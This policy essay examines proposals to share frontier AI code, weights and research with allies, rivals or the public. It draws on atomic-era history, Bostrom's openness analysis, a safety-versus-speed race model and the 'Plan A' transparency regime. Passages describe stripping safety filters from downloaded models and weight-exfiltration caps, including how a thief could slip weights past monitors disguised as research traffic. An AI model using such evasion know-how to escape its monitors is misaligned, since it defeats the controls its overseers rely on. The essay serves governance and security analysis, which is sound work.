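# Sharing frontier AI source code with allies and the world: the proposals and their security and strategic trade-offs

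## What is handed over when an AI system's code is shared?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proposals to share frontier AI would have the developers of these models, or the governments that oversee them, give outsiders something they now keep secret. Some would share it with allied governments, others with a rival state under a treaty, and the boldest with anyone who has an internet connection. Supporters hope to keep allies from having to depend on one country's goodwill, to ease an arms race, or to prevent a few companies from holding all the power that the technology may bring. Opponents answer that sharing would also help people who want to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

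Much of the disagreement about sharing "source code" comes from using the term loosely. It may mean the programs that engineers wrote, the trained model that those programs produced, or the unpublished research behind both. A recipient can do very different things with each.

### The parts of an AI system

The developers of a language model write a program that trains it, rather than writing the model itself instruction by instruction as they would an ordinary program. During training, the model processes examples, and the program adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's simulated neurons to reduce its errors. These strengths, called weights, are billions of numbers that hold whatever the model has learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands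 of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) give the fullest inventory of the parts in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and consider what each part would let a recipient do. Training code contains the network's design, or architecture, and the procedure that adjusts the weights. With it, a recipient who also has the data and computing power can train a model from start to finish. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to train a frontier model. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls over time, though. They cite estimates that training GPT-3, the strongest model available in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and that training an equally powerful model in September 2022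 cost $450,000.

Training methods are harder to specify, because engineers write only some of them into the code. The best settings for a training run are valuable because finding them takes many expensive trials, and a recipient who has them can train a better model on the same budget. Staff carry other knowledge in their heads, which Seger and colleagues call tacit knowledge and consider often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. These unpublished methods, or algorithmic secrets, are nearly worthless to a ministry with no chips or engineers, but may be the most valuable item on the list to a rival laboratory with plenty of both. This matters for one proposal, total research transparency, which would publish nearly all frontier research and keep only the weights secret.

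Training data by itself shows what the model learned from, and a well-equipped laboratory could use it to train its own model. Part of the data's value comes from the considerable labour developers put into filtering the raw text, removing duplicates and converting it into a form a model can learn from. A recipient who also gets the data-processing code can repeat that work without having to devise the methods.

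Inference code, the code that runs a model, loads the weights and turns a user's request into an answer. It has nothing to run without the weights, and it is easy to replace for anyone who has them. Seger and colleagues point out that downstream developers can write their own or have a chatbot write it. Some safety measures are part of this code, and they are the first to be removed when a recipient controls the machine. A user of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code.

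The remaining component, the weights, is a file of numbers, and Seger and colleagues list the use of weights alone as "nothing". With the architecture as well, which is a modest amount of code and often public, any competent recipient can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change what it does. This costs far less than the original training, but it is not cheap for the biggest models. Serving and fine-tuning the largest downloadable models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so their misuse is mostly limited to well-resourced actors, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the Beijing developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The file itself is easy to move, because a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte,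 which fits on a drive the size of a wallet.

A layer of ordinary software surrounds the model and connects it to the world. Developers call this layer scaffolding or a harness. It specifies which tools the model may use and how, feeds it documents or sensor readings, and carries out its commands. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, divides the model itself into datasets, code and weights and treats the wider system separately.

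The harness is valuable to outsiders even without the model's weights, as a leak in the spring of 2026 showed. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mistakenly published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leaked code was the harness and that the weights stayed secret, so the leak did not give anyone a copy of Claude. But at least some of the product's ability comes from the harness, and a competitor could study it to improve its own product. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, worried more about details of Anthropic's internal systems that might help skilled attackers get around safeguards.

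### Why "source code" means less here than in ordinary software

A standard tool can turn a word processor's source code into a working program in minutes, and anyone who can read the code can find out what the program does. But the code that trains an AI model produces a working model only after a very expensive training run. Seger and colleagues note that even a recipient who pays for that run may end up with different weights from the developer's, though the resulting model may work just as well. Reading the training code also doesn't reveal how the finished model will behave, because the training process finds the patterns the model uses and no programmer writes them down.

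The weights arguably deserve the name "source" more than the code does. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks publishers of ordinary programs to supply the form that programmers would prefer to modify. In its Q&A on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it denies that training data is the equivalent for AI, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. They commonly fine-tune the weights. On that reasoning, the weights are both the finished product and the form people edit, which are separate in ordinary software.

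Weights give a recipient with adequate hardware a working system almost at once, while code and methods give a head start on building one. The size of that head start depends on what the recipient already has.

### Open-weight and open-source release

Bengio and colleagues consider most of the models that companies say they have "open-sourced" to be only open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights but the developer withholds the training code and datasets. Their example is Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights and the code to run them, but withholds the training code and attaches a licence with restrictions that open-source software does not allow. The Open Source Initiative calls weights open source only if the developer also supplies the code that produced them and information about the data, though not necessarily the data itself.

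*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) splits the difference into grades. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes:

- The lowest class, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation. That is enough to use, alter and redistribute the model, and too little to reproduce it.
- "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and testing, still without the training datasets.
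- "Open Science" adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and snapshots of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

A scientist who wants to check a developer's claims about how a model was made needs the top grade of release. Someone who only wants to use the model, for good or ill, can do so with the bottom grade. This weakens the case for partial release as a safety measure, because the part developers publish most often, the weights, is the part that provides the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

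### Military uses and dual use

Some proposals speak of sharing the code of "military AI", a misleading phrase because it covers both software written for a particular weapon and general-purpose models with military uses. The source code of a missile's guidance software reveals how the missile finds its target and where it fails. This helps an ally who owns the same missile and an enemy who wants to defeat it, but is of little use to anyone else. With a general-purpose model, the same weights that help a hospital write software can help an intruder look for flaws in it, and a developer cannot remove the military capabilities and share the rest.

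Technologies with both civil and harmful uses are called dual-use, and smaller AI models can be dual-use too. Seger and colleagues cite work in which researchers repurposed a standard drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that once a model's weights are public, it can be difficult to tell legitimate use from malicious use.

Armed forces use general-purpose models, and what they can do with them depends heavily on the form of access. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which the company runs its own safety filters, keeps its own security-cleared staff involved, and may end the contract if the department breaks the terms. The company refused to install the model on "edge devices", meaning computers in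 the field such as those aboard a drone, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need such an installation. This is the supplier's own account of its safeguards. The contract otherwise allows all lawful purposes, so the department may still use the model for planning or logistics. OpenAI's technical argument is sound, because a weapon that must keep working when its radio link fails needs the weights on board, plus a harness that ties them to its sensors and controls. A proposal to share the "code" of such a weapon could mean sharing the harness, which would reveal how the weapon operates, or the weights, which have many other uses, or both.

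### Recipients and forms of access

The possible recipients range from a vetted agency of an allied government, such as a cyber-defence centre, to the public, which includes every adversary. Between them are allied laboratories, which have more staff than such an agency and more reasons to build on what they receive, and then inspectors from a rival state, who would check that the owner keeps to a treaty. How much a recipient can do also depends on the form of access. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and the recipient sends it requests. With on-site inspection, visitors examine code, weights or records in a room that the owner controls. A private copy puts the files on the recipient's own machines, and publication lets anyone download them.

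| Recipient | Hosted use | Inspection on site | Private copy | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied agency | Works with the model until the owner withdraws it | Checks the system before relying on it | Runs and alters it on secret networks | Cannot stop at this group |
| Allied laboratory | Builds products and research on it | Learns methods | Fine-tunes it, studies its insides | Cannot stop at this group |
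| Treaty rival's inspectors | Test behaviour only | Verify what the treaty limits | The rival state now has the model | Cannot stop at this group |
| Public | Ordinary commercial service | Impractical beyond a few auditors | Amounts to publication | Anyone runs and alters it |

Inspection protects some parts much better than others. Weights are fairly safe from an inspector without a storage device, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. But a clever training method may fit in one sentence, and an inspector who has understood it will still know it after leaving.

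Of the arrangements in the table, the private copy is the least stable. When Meta first released LLaMA, the ancestor of its Llama models, it published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Within about a week, somebody had leaked the weights onto the public internet, according to Seger and colleagues. This single case is limited evidence, since scattered academics are a poor stand-in for a defence ministry with guarded computers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Still, every extra copy needs its own security, which the owner has to trust others to provide.

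### What an owner can take back

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said a company controls the interaction with some helpers, while others "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

A developer that hosts its own model can close accounts, inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, and fix a flaw for all users at once. It loses these controls once it publishes the model. It can no longer see who runs the model, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, which malicious users have every reason not to do. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take a file down. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that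 people have already downloaded. Licences are a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

Source code is no easier to take back than weights. Anthropic removed the Claude Code package promptly, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had already made more than 40,000 copies, and IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that the code was still circulating online. Leaked code becomes outdated as the company changes its product, whereas published weights keep their original capabilities and may become more capable through other people's fine-tuning.

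Withdrawing hosted access stops further use, but the customer keeps every answer already received. Developers can use a stronger model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Even so, hosted access is easier to reverse than open-weight release, which Tse and colleagues call "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back. An owner who is unsure can therefore begin with hosted access and widen access as evidence comes in.

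## Would openness calm a race for powerful AI or speed it up?

An owner who publishes research or weights can't take them back, so the case for publishing depends a good deal on how rivals would respond. They might relax because they no longer fear what the owner is hiding. They might also use what they receive to catch up, leaving the owner no time to be careful. Statesmen and scientists argued over the same choice about the atomic bomb between 1944 and 1950, and their papers contain many of the later arguments about AI.

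### The atomic offers of 1945 to 1950

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, urged President Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he predicted that an American and British monopoly on the bomb would provoke a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He thought it mattered far less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners by then. He conceded that an early approach gambled on their good faith and might help them build one a little sooner. In July he had doubted that sharing could be safe until Russia reformed its government, but by September he had decided that demanding reform would only cause resentment.

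Stimson's offer contained little technical information. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would impound its existing bombs if all three promised not to use one without the others' consent. The three might also share future civil uses of atomic energy. Stimson wanted to consult Britain, already a partner, then settle with the Soviets, then bring in France and China, and go to the United Nations last. Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred to start with the United Nations. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Byrnes liked this route because it delayed substantive direct talks with the Soviets.

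In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written for the State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium, the dangerous plants and the stockpiles. They did not believe a simple ban policed by inspectors would work. They also wanted the United States to disclose its secrets in stages. Delegates to the United Nations would first get enough theory to judge the proposal but almost no practical know-how. The Authority would then get everything known about each field as it began work there. It would start with raw materials and might not take up weapons research until much later.

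The panel admitted that a state acting in bad faith could use even the early disclosures to speed up its own bomb programme, possibly by a year or so. They accepted the risk because the American monopoly depended on physical facilities as well as knowledge. If the plan failed partway through, the plants and bombs would still be in the United States.

This reassurance applies better to AI research than to model weights. A country that published its training methods would still have its chips and data centres, but publishing its weights would give away the finished product.

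Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, kept the Authority and the stages but put much more emphasis on punishment. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority full production know-how only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal, which Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram. Gromyko wanted to begin by banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones.

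On 30 December 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that the Soviet Union again objected to losing the veto. The plan had failed by early 1947.

Each government had asked the other to give up its main protection first. OSTI explains that American leaders, who were demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls, and that Soviet leaders would not surrender the veto. A better sequence of steps could have helped only if Soviet leaders wanted an agreement and thought one possible. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily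 think an agreement possible or even desirable. Nobody tried Stimson's direct approach, so the failure at the United Nations is weak evidence against it.

The physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the Anglo-American bomb project in 1943, thought the negotiators should have started with openness. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) made public the advice he had been giving American leaders in private since 1944. He wanted countries to open their scientific, industrial and military activities to each other, because governments that couldn't see what others were doing would never trust a control agreement. According to NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, he refused to join the 1950 Stockholm appeal to abolish nuclear weapons because he insisted that any approach must start from a full exchange of information. He thought the offer was worth making even if the Soviets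 declined, since a refusal would look like a confession of weakness.

Bohr acknowledged that openness would demand greater changes from countries building new societies "in temporary seclusion", by which he clearly meant the Soviet Union. A formally equal exchange would have required much more of one side, and the only remedy he offered was a general readiness to help.

Bohr's idea eventually got a partial trial. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the arms-control physicist Frank von Hippel credits a set of Soviet initiatives between 1986 and 1989 with helping to end the nuclear arms race. They opened the country's weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. This supports Bohr, although the Soviet leader at the time wanted openness. Such scrutiny also shows outsiders what a state has without necessarily teaching them how to build it.

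### Bostrom's separation of the kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar separation for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishing openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. When he says "openness" without qualification, he means the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He does not list weights separately.

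He expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good. Using an algorithm doesn't use it up, so publication lets more people apply existing techniques at little extra cost. He thought the gain would be small because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published regularly. Leading developers have since become more secretive, so publishing their work would release more today.

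In the long run, publication also affects the incentive to invent. A company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it and may spend less on research. But firms still have reasons to invest in research, because they need skilled researchers of their own to use other people's ideas, inventors get a head start even where copying is legal, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Laboratories that publish also waste less effort repeating each other's work. Bostrom concludes that a single developer's voluntary decision to publish would probably speed progress, while a rule requiring every developer to publish might speed or slow it.

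He thinks faster progress would probably do more good than harm in the near and medium term, except in weapons. "Open-sourcing the code for autonomous weapons seems undesirable", he writes, and he had not heard anyone call for it. Such an exception is rarely possible for basic research, because most of it is dual-use.

Bostrom's judgement of openness becomes more negative when he considers systems at least as capable as people. He asks how openness would affect the control problem, which is how to build a system that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever commands it serves the common good. Openness might bring such systems sooner, which would benefit people alive today who would otherwise not live to see them, but would leave less time for safety research. Bostrom gives this little weight because he doubts that a bit more openness would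 change the speed much.

He gives far more weight to how close the race would be. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them stay near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to design and test its controls after the rest of the system works. It has time to do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it must skip the work or let a less careful rival go first. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. And with many competitors, at least one will probably press ahead without adequate safeguards.

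Published weights would narrow the gap as well, although followers would still need chips to train the next model.

A close race also makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". Bostrom accepts that openness generally makes monopoly less likely, but says it could help a small group win if chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, because the group could add that idea to everything others have published. When computing power is scarce, openness favours the governments and companies that can buy it.

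Openness also lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thinks developers can more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Outside researchers may correct that bias, and he favours partial openness that lets them contribute without learning too much else.

| What the developer opens | Expected benefit | Expected danger | Bostrom's judgement |
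|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Wider use, less monopoly | Closer race at the end | Less costly early than late |
| Safety techniques | Others can build more safely | May reveal other secrets | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Trust, and less pressure to cut safety | Little | Generally good |

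He gives no separate judgement on data. But data is one of the two advantages that remain once code is public, so publishing data too should make the race even closer.

Bostrom sees a flaw in the strategy that the timing in the first row suggests, which is to publish while the stakes are low and stop before they become high. Rivals have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose, but they can't rely on a policy of openness that the developer can reverse. OpenAI, which he describes as having openness "built into its brand identity", later kept the weights of its strongest models secret.

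### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Bostrom's mixed judgement on capabilities goes back to an earlier model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a great deal by cutting safety when µ is small.

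A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose at first that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, or ε/2. Winning is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *s*ε/2. It also loses ε/*n*, again ε/2, because it might have won anyway and would now win with a riskier system. At full safety (*s* = 1) the gain and the loss cancel, and below that the loss is greater. Both teams therefore stay at full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

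If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which in this case is *c*/2. A weak team skimps on safety because it seldom wins and so rarely bears the added risk. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. The runner-up can overtake by accepting more risk than the leader, so the leader lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. The leader's safety level is then *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the margin is larger than *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. The average risk over all possible capabilities is 5/12, or about 42%.

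The same equations give the following risks of disaster for other cases with µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams nearly halves the risk wherever there is any, and adding three teams makes the race dangerous even when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk less consistently. With two teams, low enmity (*e* = 0.2) and little weight on skill (µ = 0.5), the risk is 72% if teams know only their own capabilities and 35% if they also know each other's. The race is always safest when teams know neither, but that condition hardly exists any more. Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to reality in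 2013, when nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Developers now measure their own models constantly, and rivals can test the ones that are on sale.

The model covers what teams know about each other's progress, not the sharing of code, but its formula *s* = Δ/*e* can be roughly extended to it. Suppose the leader has a margin of 0.6 and enmity is 1, so the risk is 40%. If the leader publishes its source code and training methods and its margin falls to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. If publishing also halves the enmity, the safety level returns to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the risk to 40%. In the model, then, a leader with a small margin makes the race safer by publishing only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than its lead does. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. Stimson made much the same bet when he accepted that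 the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner, and total transparency in AI research would repeat it. The model can't show whether the bet is a good one, because its numbers don't correspond to anything people have measured.

The teams in the model also can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination might let teams agree to take more care, but they don't model it. This is a large omission for anyone considering a treaty, because inspectors would need the same knowledge that makes the unregulated race more dangerous. A leader who can verify that the runner-up is keeping its precautions has less reason to drop its own. The model also leaves out criminals who download somebody else's weights, because it assumes only the winning team can cause a disaster.

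### Several open systems or one secret project

These arguments treat a narrow lead as the danger. Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, worries more about what a secret project would do with a wide lead. On his blog, Continuations, he responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to reach artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China does. Wenger also wants to protect freedom and democracy, but he rejects a secretive effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and calls for several superintelligences to be developed in the open.

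There are good arguments for this view. The public would have to trust the leaders of a secret project without knowing their goals or being able to restrain them. In *Clopen AI*, a survey of the openness debate, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create such systems. A secret project is also unlikely to be the only one. Stimson expected exclusion to make the Soviets work harder, and they did pursue a crash programme during the negotiations. The realistic alternative to open development may therefore be two secret projects, each unsure how far ahead or how careful the other is. A leading project could use its spare time for safety, as Bostrom suggests, only if it knew it had that time.

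The weaker part of the case is the hope that several powerful systems would keep each other in check. Bostrom objects that developers who build on the same published code may all reproduce the same flaw, so their systems could fail together. Systems that balance each other also needn't protect people, just as competition among early humans didn't protect the other human species they displaced. And if some future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, every additional group that can make it adds to the chance that someone will use it. Bostrom allows that AI systems might instead compete to serve people, as companies compete for customers, but he doubts this would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

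Wenger's several systems would also require more than published code. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so publishing source code and methods might produce only a handful of builders, most of them already powerful. Open weights would reach far more people, but those people would still depend on someone else to train the next model. Those who mainly fear an unaccountable project could get much of what they want if it were open about its goals, capabilities and governance, even if it shared no code. This would leave a monopoly in place, so it wouldn't satisfy people who object to the monopoly itself.

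## What would it mean to publish all frontier AI research to the world?

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed current plan for ending the secrecy of AI projects and preventing a successful one from gaining a monopoly. Under its Plan A, AI companies would publish nearly all the source code and training methods behind frontier models but keep the weights secret. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the United States and China use the plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

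### The deal that would have to come first

If American laboratories published their research without a deal, China would gain their methods and give nothing back. Plan A therefore makes publication part of a deal that both governments can verify. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes the first steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and the conspicuous power use of large data centres, and the team estimates that they could find 98.5%. Those chips then go to licensed sites that the other side's auditors may inspect.

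*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan. He estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Under the plan, each government would keep regulating its own companies while checking on the other's. Both would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would then use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend.

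Under the deal, the United States and China would each build new data centres that the other could destroy if the deal collapsed. They could do this by installing kill switches, or by putting the American sites in Mongolia and the Chinese sites in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

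### How the research would become public

Plan A separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, who may send in any request, but only verified model outputs may come out. Research data centres hold the chips for experiments and training runs, everything a company needs to produce new weights. Tech companies would still own and operate them, on shared campuses where American and Chinese monitoring devices record what each company does. The records go into three databases:

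- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the numbers a model computes while it works, some of the training data and some of the settings for training runs. Nobody may look at it directly, not even the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including all the code, the prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. It stays on the campus, but anyone may ask for any part of it.
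- The public database records all information that enters or leaves the campus.

A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing information would prevent the whole internal record from being released at once. People would bid for a share of this bandwidth to get the information they want, and whatever they bought would also go into the public database, so nobody could buy private access. In practice, almost every new algorithm would become public immediately.

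Besides reading the published material, anyone could buy computing time on the campus and work with the same access as the company's researchers. They could test partly trained models, watch a training run's errors fall, or have an AI analyse the records. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the public could run fine-tuning experiments too. Customers' conversations would stay private, although the plan requires logs when people use AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics.

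### What one megabyte a second protects

The cap relies on weights being far larger than code. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a strict enough limit could stop thieves from taking a model even if they had complete control of the servers that run it. Such a limit is also fairly simple to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* says that Anthropic already includes limits of this kind in its ASL-3 security measures.

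The open-weight model Kimi K3 has a published size of 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model of that size is a 1.4-terabyte file, which takes about 16 days to send at one megabyte per second. At that speed, 100 megabytes of code takes 100 seconds.

| What leaves the campus | Size | Time with the whole channel | Time with 1% of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
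| Source code | 100 megabytes | 100 seconds | Under 3 hours |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 1.4 terabytes | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 5.6 terabytes | 65 days | 18 years |

A thief who bought the whole channel for 16 days would be easy to notice, and would also publish the stolen model, because the public database copies everything that leaves. The realistic danger is a thief who disguises the weights as ordinary research traffic and sends them slowly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that smuggling weights out over the network would take decades, but a cap of one megabyte a second would not by itself slow a thief that much. For the 1.4-terabyte file to take twenty years, the thief would have to be limited to about 0.2% of the channel. The estimate therefore holds only if monitors catch nearly all disguised traffic, the cap is much tighter, or the models are far larger.

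The cap doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, and under Plan A it isn't meant to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, points out that some insights can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The cap also can't stop a dangerous piece of text, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which could be sent in a fraction of a second. The plan lets the campus withhold a small amount of sensitive information besides the weights, but somebody would have to decide what qualifies, quickly and under suspicion from both governments.

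Weights must also travel to the inference data centres, by a high-capacity route because the files are so large. The cap on public information doesn't cover this route, so the inference sites need strong security of their own. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and says it can be built with existing technology. But its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. Plan A needs similar protection for models that serve customers worldwide. Even perfect security at the inference sites wouldn't stop customers from distilling the models.

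### Four regimes and what would leak from each

The AI Futures team compares total research transparency with three more restrictive regimes. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Weights may leave for the inference sites, and reports may leave if both sides approve them. The researchers also go home, which is how the team expects most leaks to happen. Algorithmic security is meant to prevent those leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to communicate anything to the outside. Even an auditor's report is a risk, because someone might hide information in its wording, so governments would have to trust a handful of auditors whom they could barely question. Under a shutdown, governments ban large-scale AI research.

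| Regime | What outsiders learn | New frontier models? | Team's estimate of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved, possibly redacted reports | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is little new to learn | No | No estimate |

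The team calls these percentages very rough guesses and says its members are not security experts. Total transparency leaks less than 100% because some progress comes from huge collections of training data or methods that work only at great scale, which a small secret project couldn't use even if it knew about them. Total transparency would leak 20 percentage points more to such a project than filtered transparency would. The gap is fairly small because researchers who go home every night would leak a great deal anyway.

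How much the leak matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. RAND equates current algorithmic progress with roughly tripling computing power each year. If a secret project receives a fixed share *f* of this progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then after five years each of its chips will do the work of 3^(5*f*) chips today. The table gives this multiplier for each regime, at today's rate of progress and at two slower rates chosen for illustration.

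| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Total (67%) | Filtered (47%) | Algorithmic security (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (today's rate) | 40 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 times (half as fast) | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 times | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

In one branch of the scenario, China hides computing power equal to 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. After five years of full publication at today's rate of progress, that computing power would be equivalent to 20 million H100s, a fifth of the total used for AI research worldwide in the scenario at the start of 2029. If regulators could hold progress to 1.3 times a year, it would be equivalent to only 1.2 million. A secret project would then gain about as much under full publication as it would under near-total secrecy at today's rate of progress.

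The team's recommendation makes sense only given its view that protecting algorithms from a determined state is incredibly difficult. Its main defence is therefore to have fewer new algorithms to protect, with regulators steering companies towards improving models with more chips rather than cleverer methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less pessimistic about secrecy. They think insights are harder to protect than weights, but that the problem is "not intractable". If they are right, filtered transparency or algorithmic security would leak less than the team assumes, and publication would have greater downsides by comparison.

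### What publication would buy

The team worries more about bad regulation than secret projects. Under its deal, regulators must decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which designs to ban, and whether to accept a company's safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough to train or use). If the research stays secret, the only experts who know enough to advise the regulators work for the companies being regulated. Showing the research to rival companies would help, since each would readily report the others' recklessness, but all of them would be biased against rules for the whole industry. Publishing the research would let academics, courts and journalists check the arguments too.

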